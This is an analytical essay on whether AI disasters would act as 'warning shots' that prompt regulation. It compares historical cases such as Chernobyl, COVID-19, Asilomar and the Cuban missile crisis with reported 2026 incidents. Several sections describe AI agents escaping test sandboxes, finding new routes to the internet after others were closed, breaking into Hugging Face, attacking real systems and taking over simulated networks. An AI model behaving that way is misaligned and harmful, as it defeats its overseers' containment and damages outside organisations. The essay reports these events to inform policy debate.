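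The Chernobyl accident was too serious to play down. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours. But their domestic responses varied widely. Italy's was among the strictest, even though it had no reactors of the Soviet design and so could not have had the same accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. France continued its nuclear programme, and the last surviving reactor at Chernobyl itself ran until December 2000.

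COVID-19 is the pessimists' favourite example. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks before 2020, and scientists still argue over whether one started the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence. It argues that even a remote chance that a leak started the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments on making viruses more dangerous, and that few scientists carry out such experiments. In August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

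Governments have also done surprisingly little about cheaper precautions, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses or improving the air in public buildings. They spent enormous sums on COVID-19 itself, including on vaccines, but their attention did not extend to preventing the next pandemic. COVID-19 was an unusual focusing event because it lasted for years and affected everyone. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* links its effects to a flood of true and false information and to political polarisation. A large AI disaster might well happen in similar conditions.

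These cases fit Kingdon's theory, but they may make it look stronger than it is. Researchers can usually find an earlier proposal behind a successful law, but they can easily overlook prepared proposals that failed even after a disaster. Preparation seems to be necessary more often than it is sufficient. For example, politicians didn't adopt a lasting ban on dangerous virus research after COVID-19, even though the United States had paused funding for some of it between 2014 and 2017 and so had given them a model to copy.

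### Restraint without a disaster

Scientists have occasionally held back before anything went wrong. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but the experiments might have produced dangerous bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than feared.

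Asilomar is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to pause until safeguards are ready, since scientists broadly kept to the pause and the research later flourished. But pausing was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI developers. The government paid for much of the work and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so a seven-month delay did not threaten anyone's company. Berg and his colleagues also did not have to persuade a hostile audience, because the scientists whose work would be delayed had proposed the pause themselves.

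### No fire alarm

The pessimists doubt that people would even recognise a warning about AI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of the eight groups made up of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

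If students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, at least one student would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw two people who looked calm.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. There may be plenty of signs that AGI is near, but he thinks their meaning is "always going to be arguable". His example is chess, which some people once thought a computer could master only by becoming more generally intelligent. When IBM's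 Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier than it had seemed.

Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, and the argument is less convincing when applied to accidents. Everyone hears about a disaster with victims on the same day, so it creates some of the common knowledge that a research result does not. People may still not agree on what the disaster means.

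One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could prepare in a similar way by announcing in advance how they would respond to particular kinds of incident. *Warning shots*, an essay on an online forum, describes how its writer ignored an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test showed high levels of fat in the blood, then changed almost immediately. No harm had occurred yet, but doctors had agreed long before on what counts as a high level.

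Some people who have thought at length about AI risk say that a disaster would hardly change their minds. Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers asked sceptics, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, what would change their estimate. Incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage would raise it only to 0.25%. Evidence from an evaluation group that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise it to 1%. The small increase after a disaster may be reasonable, since the sceptics might expect a strong public reaction that would reduce the risk. Still, their answers suggest that a test result could persuade some sceptics more than a large number of deaths would.

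### Confusion, fear and old news

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most disasters would be confusing as they happened. In her example, an AI system that controls intensive care equipment decides that letting patients die would reduce costs and suffering, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

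Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already have a view of the world in which it would be alarming, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning for her because she knew enough linguistics to have firm ideas about what computers could not do with language. Her first conversation with it shocked her, and she left her job to campaign. Millions of others tried ChatGPT and found it amusing or useful. She therefore advises explaining the danger now instead of waiting for a disaster to alarm people.

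The hospital story is plausible, but it depends on nobody keeping good records. The Hugging Face intrusion was just as confusing at first, but investigators connected it with OpenAI's agents in about a week because the company had logs of what the agents had done. Elmore's scenario is most likely where an AI system runs inside many organisations that don't share information, and a duty to report incidents would make it less likely.

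Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worries more about a strong reaction than a weak one. He argues that a good response to AI requires people to get many things right, and a disaster would only make them afraid. Frightened governments might slow down the more careful developers and leave the reckless ones alone, much as Italy closed its own reactors after Chernobyl. They might also conclude that AI is so powerful that they must build it first. Rules written in a panic can last for decades.

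Bensinger estimated the effect of a warning shot, while cautioning that his numbers were unstable guesses. He imagined a disaster in 2023 in a world where AGI would arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of a good outcome. He gave an 85% chance that the disaster would make no major difference, a 12% chance that it would make the situation much worse, and a 3% chance that it would make it much better.

Bensinger's numbers are less discouraging than they seem. If the chance of a good outcome is 1%, making things worse can reduce it by at most one percentage point, so the expected loss is no more than 0.12 points. A 3% chance of improvement outweighs that loss if the improvement raises the odds from 1% to more than 5%. Anyone as pessimistic as Bensinger could therefore welcome the political effects of a warning shot on balance, leaving aside the deaths it caused. A panicky response is a greater risk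 for people who think the odds are already good, and they should worry about it more than he does.

*Will there be warning shots?* describes a slower kind of failure, in which people get used to each slightly worse event. Around 2010, people sometimes said that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Both have since happened in laboratory tests, and the supplement calls humanity's response a collective shrug. The attempts were rare, contrived and incompetent. The next ones will be a little more competent, but by then attempted escapes will be familiar, so the behaviour may never be both new and obviously dangerous.

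The supplement also predicts that people would draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survived would come from a relatively weak system, so companies could blame a terrorist for misusing it or argue that a smarter model would have refused to help.

Events since the supplement appeared in August 2025 support only part of this. The Hugging Face intrusion was the kind of escape that tests had foreshadowed, and OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training and changing its rules. The supplement also contrasts AI companies with air-crash investigators and with NASA, which traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. OpenAI and the outside investigators traced the intrusion to the agents' incentives but did not explain what was going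 on inside the models, so OpenAI cannot be as confident in its fixes as NASA's engineers could be in theirs.

### What an effective warning shot would need

In 2026, AI governance researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence set out eight conditions for a warning shot to bring about effective action:

- **Likely:** the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- **Timely:** it comes early enough for a response to prevent something worse.
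- **Visceral:** people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
- **Sudden:** it happens in a short time, so that society experiences a single moment instead of a gradual change.
- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what people had thought plausible.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.
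- **Response available:** somebody has a well-designed policy ready and is in a position to promote it.

They applied these conditions to several possible disasters, leaving out the last condition because it depends more on preparation than on the event. The table gives rough judgements on two of their cases and on the Hugging Face intrusion, which meets some of the conditions much better than others.

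| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible | Happened |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | Hardly |
| Sudden | Yes | Only if it stands out from earlier attacks | Partly |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe | More to the public than to specialists |
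| Attributed to AI | Very difficult | Fairly likely | Yes |
| Backlash | Weak | Probably becomes spending on defence | Divided |
| Response available | Screening of DNA orders | Security rules for utilities | Outside investigations, better isolation |

Even a horrifying pandemic might not bring restraint, because people might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still dispute the origins of both COVID-19 and the influenza of 1918, and a virus designed with an AI's help might carry no trace of it. The developer's records might contain evidence, but an attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that leaves no records with anyone. A developer that found evidence would have reasons not to disclose it. Meanwhile, doctors would be using AI to design vaccines, and many people would conclude that the world needed more AI. Governments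 coping with mass illness might also have little time for AI policy while development continued.

How strongly people feel an attack on infrastructure depends more on how much it interrupts daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

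An infrastructure attack would be easier to trace to AI than a pandemic would, because agents work at a recognisable speed and developers can search their logs. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign this way. It then argued that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defence, and similar arguments could turn anger about an infrastructure attack into demand for more AI. If a hostile government were responsible, the public would probably blame that government rather than AI. Attacks on infrastructure have also become familiar, so each new one would have to be considerably worse to seem like a turning point.

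The eight conditions are hard to meet together. If each had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, all eight would hold only about 6% of the time. In reality they are connected, since a very severe event would meet several at once. The historical cases also suggest that a warning can work without meeting all of them. Thalidomide did its damage over four years, mostly in other countries, and still changed American law in three months. A bill was already in Congress, so the condition that the researchers set aside may be the most important.

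Whether a warning shot needs to produce backlash depends on what people want from it. A worldwide halt to developing superintelligence probably requires widespread hostility to AI, but even people who are enthusiastic about AI could support a rule that outsiders must investigate every serious escape. The researchers' pessimism is therefore more convincing about a halt than about modest restraint.

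### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

As a warning shot, the intrusion is strongest on attribution. OpenAI identified its own agents and let outsiders read their transcripts, so nobody seriously disputes that AI carried out the attack. The main weakness is the lack of visceral effect, because the theft of credentials and code left nothing to show on television, and the news came out in stages over about six weeks.

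Anthropic's disclosure of similar failures on 30 July helped make up for this. Two rival companies had now reported such failures within ten days, which made the intrusion harder to dismiss as a fluke.

The reaction at Hugging Face itself supports the researchers' doubts about backlash, because its chief executive wanted defenders to have more access to AI. OpenAI's position partly resembles that of the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the protections work when they are switched on. But it also publicly called the incident a warning shot, which the nuclear industry would hardly have done.

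Some proposals were ready or nearly ready. METR had a plan for independent investigations of the worst incidents. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, proposes a council to review incidents and near misses. For each one, the council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. The plan needs no new agency or law, so officials could adopt it before the opportunity to act passed. The council would produce better information, which would be useful but would not itself restrain AI releases.

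On this evidence, the intrusion was a good warning to specialists and to OpenAI, but a rather poor focusing event for everyone else. That judgement could still change, since Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years (here, until July 2028). A second, more harmful escape would also probably make people reinterpret the first.

### Whether leaders need a warning shot

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks both sides are using the wrong comparisons. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* he argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in most earlier cases because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and might come without any smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war with a rival power. Krueger adds that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and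 that most people seem inattentive to the danger or confused about it, rather than indifferent. Public statements, job losses and minor incidents could all draw their attention without mass deaths.

His best example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

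Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons early but did not hold back. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American effort to build one. Both superpowers then accumulated thousands of weapons, though they knew that a war could kill their own leaders. A government that believed in superintelligence might likewise decide that building it was dangerous but that letting a rival build it first would be worse.

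The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and some restraint followed. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so this proposal, too, had been prepared before the crisis. The treaty did not stop the arms race, but it is a reasonable model of what an AI near miss might achieve. The leaders had felt the danger personally, which supports Krueger's point about self-interest but not his hope that a scare won't be needed.

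A common reply to Krueger is that most people's beliefs are partly emotional, so a sound argument about extinction may change very little until something makes the danger feel real. This doesn't require a real disaster. In October 1983, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most a minor cause, because he had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw it and the treaty had many other causes. Still, realistic scenarios and demonstrations may produce some of the feeling that a disaster would, without any victims, though people may suspect that someone has exaggerated them to make a point.

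### The ethics of hoping for a disaster

Elmore's first objection to hoping for warning shots is moral. The purpose of AI safety is to prevent disasters, so she finds it callous to hope for one because it would make campaigning easier. Krueger asks readers to imagine telling the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people were too stupid to understand it until some of them had died.

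The objection is right about hope but does not apply to every preference about disasters. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is coming can consistently prefer that a small accident come first and prevent it, just as a town might prefer a minor flood that exposes a weak dam. Judging the catastrophe to be worse does not give anyone permission to let the small accident happen. Its victims never agreed to be harmed so that others could learn, and Bensinger's and Elmore's arguments show that people might easily learn nothing from it.

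Hoping for a warning shot can also distort what people do. Campaigners who are counting on a disaster may neglect the precautions that would prevent it, or exaggerate minor incidents until nobody believes them. A developer may be tempted to say it will support strict rules once there is clear evidence of harm, while other people bear the risk in the meantime.

Preparing for a disaster involves neither problem. Campaigners can draft laws, officials can decide in advance which incidents would trigger a pause, and developers can agree to let outsiders investigate. These steps would all be useful if a disaster opened a policy window, and most would also make a disaster less likely. Kefauver's staff began their work years before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

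## The case that incidents and dangers are overstated

Preparing for an AI disaster is a poor use of effort if the dangers are much smaller than developers and campaigners believe. Many people think they are, for different reasons. Some believe companies exaggerate what their models can do. Others accept that the models are capable but regard the Hugging Face intrusion as ordinary negligence. A third group expects better defences to reduce harm more than limits on models would. Writers often conflate these claims, although a person can accept any one and reject the rest.

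### Exaggerated abilities

Sceptics often cite GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

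OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, but mostly about when the harm would come. Machine-written spam and fake reviews became common a few years later, once models could write well enough. Still, the episode led many people to discount developers' worries about their own products.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, directed this suspicion at a rival, Anthropic, in April 2026, two weeks after it had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He said OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases. The $100 million price was a little unfair, since Anthropic had promised to give away up to that amount in usage credits for the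 project. But companies often give away samples to win customers, and the restriction certainly made Mythos famous.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, the founder of the security firm AISLE, describes a test that gave small, cheap models the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws. Most of these models were free to download.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Spot a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD | All 8 models succeeded |
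| Recognise that the same FreeBSD code is safe after the repair | Correct in 6 of 19 runs |
| Work out a subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Recognise that a suspicious-looking piece of Java code is harmless | Several small models succeeded where many larger ones failed |

One of the models that spotted the FreeBSD flaw cost only $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The models' rankings also changed from task to task. One model correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the faulty OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that the expert system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it published the full transcripts for others to check.

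AISLE had shown the models where to look, which removes much of the difficulty. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, nearly all without a serious flaw. If a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them dangerous, and a model flags all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it raises about 500 false alarms, and only one warning in 51 is real. Giving the model one of the ten dangerous functions skips most of that search. AISLE's prompts sometimes also included hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number gets too large and wraps around.

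Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on how the models would do in an unaided search, but replies that a well-designed system narrows the search automatically before querying the model. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, gives this reply some support. Small models scanned whole codebases, without hand-picked extracts, and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So the use of hand-picked code is now only a weak objection to the claim that cheap models can find flaws. A tool built on them can still be useless if people have to clear too many false alarms. Fort blames this kind of noise for ending the programme through which the software project curl paid for bug reports.

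Attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 304 bytes at a time, and Mythos's attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. When AISLE gave the small models the problem, none proposed this. Some suggested other methods that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't test them. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, neither AISLE's study nor a second one settles whether Mythos is better at building attacks, but both predict that the gap will close.

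AISLE's tests therefore show that Mythos's ability to find flaws was less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement suggested. This isn't especially reassuring, because if a model that anyone can download finds flaws like these, criminals can use it too. The tests imply that releasing Mythos adds less risk than it seemed to, because more of the danger already exists.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, goes further in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, arguing that Mythos was a modest improvement on an ability that models had had for years. Anthropic's previous model had already found more than 500 serious flaws, and on one well-known security test Mythos scored 83.1% against its predecessor's 66.6%. Newport calls this solid incremental progress. The same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

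Newport has a stronger case about Anthropic's most striking result, the attacks on Firefox. He cites a researcher who noticed that the attacks worked only with some common security features switched off. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos succeeded fully in 72% of attempts, but in only 4.4% after Anthropic removed the two flaws Mythos relied on most.

Some sceptics relied on the same evidence, so their agreement was less independent than it looked. Newport cites both Fort's experiment and a statement by Hugging Face's chief executive, but a reader pointed out that the chief executive was describing that experiment. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists several other prominent writers and security experts who quoted the same tests.

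Newport advises readers to discount almost everything AI companies say about their models until outsiders have checked it. A simple calculation suggests that he is roughly right. Suppose companies raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and, because alarm attracts attention, about 40% of harmless ones. Someone who initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should raise the estimate only to 33% after a company's alarm. If an independent test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones flagged the model instead, the estimate should rise from 20% to 82%.

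OpenAI did much of what Altman had mocked when it restricted Astra less than four months after his remark. That restriction is hard to dismiss as marketing too, because it involved pausing internal work, which is expensive.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since provided the independent check. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute had already found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks, which suggested that the recent gains weren't limited to Anthropic. On 1 December 2026 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test, a simulated company network with strong security controls called Zero Energy. The institute had deliberately left a route for the models to find in the earlier test, but it left none in this one.

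GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to its fastest run. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

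Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where a human attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately. Assuming Sol had the same advantage, the error probably doesn't explain why it failed and both Astra models succeeded.

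The network also had no security team watching it, no cloud services and no real users. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate above about 78% on this particular network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than this test required. That seems right about their skill, but their success rate against a real company could easily be lower, because alert staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

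Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement. On a test using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

By December 2026, it was no longer reasonable to treat the best models' hacking ability as mostly hype. But the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a sceptic can accept its results and still argue that the public version of Astra adds little danger. How much danger it adds depends on how well the safeguards work.

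### Ordinary negligence

People who accept these abilities can still think that the models got too much credit for July's intrusion. The law professor Kate Klonick makes this case in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards, misconfigured its test environment and exposed another company to harm. Yet Klonick observes that it told a story of models so capable and persistent that they broke free. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

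Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about a product also advertise its power. On this view, campaigners who saw the intrusion as a step towards uncontrollable superintelligence were helping OpenAI's marketing. She thinks the company responded to a real failure by describing it in the most flattering way available, and she does not accuse it of staging the incident.

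The description matters because it affects which rules lawmakers choose. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an off switch, the AI Kill Switch Act. That is the obvious remedy for an overpowerful machine, but it would leave most of the problem unaddressed if the problem is a careless company. Klonick also worries that a bad rule would be hard to remove, like the rules behind cookie notices on websites, which have survived although people know they achieve little.

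Evidence published after Klonick's article supports her point about the off switch. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June and chose not to. However, she overstates how much her remedies differ from the bill, since both would make companies report safety incidents.

Other critics object to the word "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the intrusion. She thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its product look powerful. Several official investigations into the intrusion have since begun, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour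 may end up preparing the company's defence. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also calls the word misleading, but takes the incidents seriously and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies to cruder versions of this view that its author met on social media. The author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says it is ridiculous to call the incident a marketing stunt, since OpenAI's models hacked a partner, OpenAI failed to notice for days, and the police got involved. Some people object that software has no intentions, and he answers that a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether it does. Others told him that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data, which he thinks would be a reason to worry more.

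His most useful point is that companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. Klonick nearly agrees. She concedes that people who had warned about such an escape can plausibly say they were right, but rejects their account of what went wrong.

A serious incident usually requires both dangerous behaviour and poor containment. Suppose agents try to get out of their test environment in 2% of runs, and the isolation fails in 1% of those attempts. In 100,000 runs, there would be 2,000 attempts and 20 escapes. Halving either rate would halve the escapes. A company can lower the rate of attempts by training its models differently, and the rate of isolation failures by building better sandboxes.

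The two rates aren't independent, though, because an agent that keeps trying new routes makes more attempts and also makes each barrier more likely to fail. Klonick wrote that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", which fairly describes May and June. But in early July OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used, and within about a day the agents found another way onto the internet. Better engineering would still have helped a great deal, but a sandbox that is adequate for ordinary software may be inadequate for an agent that constantly searches it for weaknesses.

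Carelessness at OpenAI also can't explain similar behaviour at Anthropic and the UK institute, which had different staff and setups. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its own incidents to failures in the test environment. But Claude kept attacking after Anthropic had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted against real people and organisations during tests run by the UK institute.

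Critics who accuse OpenAI of negligence are assuming that its models are dangerous. Negligence means taking too little care against a harm that a sensible person would expect. If critics say that OpenAI should have isolated its agents better, they imply that a competent company would have expected the agents to attack other people's systems if they could.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to the intrusion. Perrow developed the theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that when a system has many closely connected parts, small faults will occasionally combine in ways nobody predicted, however careful the staff are. The theory fits the events of May quite well, when one agent's stray file led others to build a message board. It fits the breach less well, because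 staff had known about the message board for two weeks.

Klonick's account is probably right about what OpenAI should have done differently in July 2026. It is a less reliable guide to later models, because as agents get better at escaping isolation, developers will need stricter isolation to count as careful.

### Better defences instead of restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case against restricting models that relies on neither exaggeration nor carelessness. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. oliviahelens's rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes their description of AI as a "tool that we can and should remain in control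 of". They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

A new technology has large effects only once organisations build it into their work, which they usually do slowly. According to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This gives society time to adapt and many points at which to intervene.

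Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can prevent its own misuse. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be writing an advertisement or trying to steal a password, and the request may be worded the same way in both cases. The email provider, the browser and the bank are better placed to stop the theft, because they can see where the message goes and what happens next. These defences work whichever model the thief used. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies can fail completely if one of them leaks its weights or a foreign rival publishes a similar model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

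Several events of 2026 support them. When safeguards on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of attack code, it used Chinese models with downloadable weights instead. Soon afterwards Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mainly as lobbying by companies that want to protect open models from regulation, but the complaint behind it was genuine. Fort likewise fears that restricting models like Mythos could give one company control of an essential defensive tool.

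Open models also help attackers, and nobody can suspend a criminal's downloaded copy. According to Platformer, a freely available model as strong as Mythos might well help hackers more than defenders.

Restrictions may not delay the spread of cyber capabilities for long. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, limited access will have given defenders only some months to make repairs. Since those repairs build resilience, restriction and resilience conflict less than the debate suggests.

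Zero Energy was a partial test of resilience. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The two Astra models still defeated it in every run they finished. These preventive measures were not enough on their own, although a security team might have stopped the attacks. Defences that worked well against human attackers may also need more staff or automation, because a night of work by a capable attacker costs $168.

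Harm during internal use is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on slow adoption. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the main model behind the attack. That model was a research prototype that banks and hospitals had never heard of, so they had no time to adapt to it. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage, but only after the agents had got deep into its network.

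Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is deployment, whether or not the public has access. This is sensible, but it changes what their argument implies. Possible victims can't monitor OpenAI's training runs, even if they protect their own passwords. So if deployment includes internal tests, some of the most important defences have to be inside the developer, which controls the agents and holds the records of what they did.

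Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which offers a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Although they are two of the best-known critics of AI alarm, they don't treat the incidents as invented or trivial. They describe the intrusions as losses of control and add further cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

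### What each claim asks of regulators

People who think companies exaggerate should oppose any restriction based only on a developer's account of its own model. But they have good reason to support compulsory outside testing, because only outside testers can settle whether the developer is telling the truth. The UK institute was able to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. A law could guarantee that kind of access instead of leaving it to a company's goodwill.

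The negligence argument leads Klonick to call for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal hacking tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover internal use, where the breach happened. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for damage whether or not it was careless, so the argument about "rogue" agents would matter much less in court. But strict liability would deter catastrophes only weakly, because no company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

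Supporters of resilience would spend public money on repairing widely used software and protecting hospitals and utilities. They would give defenders broad access to strong models, including downloadable ones, and oppose licensing that limits who may build or publish a model. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, they should also want developers to warn possible victims early. OpenAI staff noticed unapproved internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke in. If OpenAI had been required to report it then, online services could have used those weeks to search for exposed passwords and access tokens.

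## Whether dangerous behaviour can be foreseen

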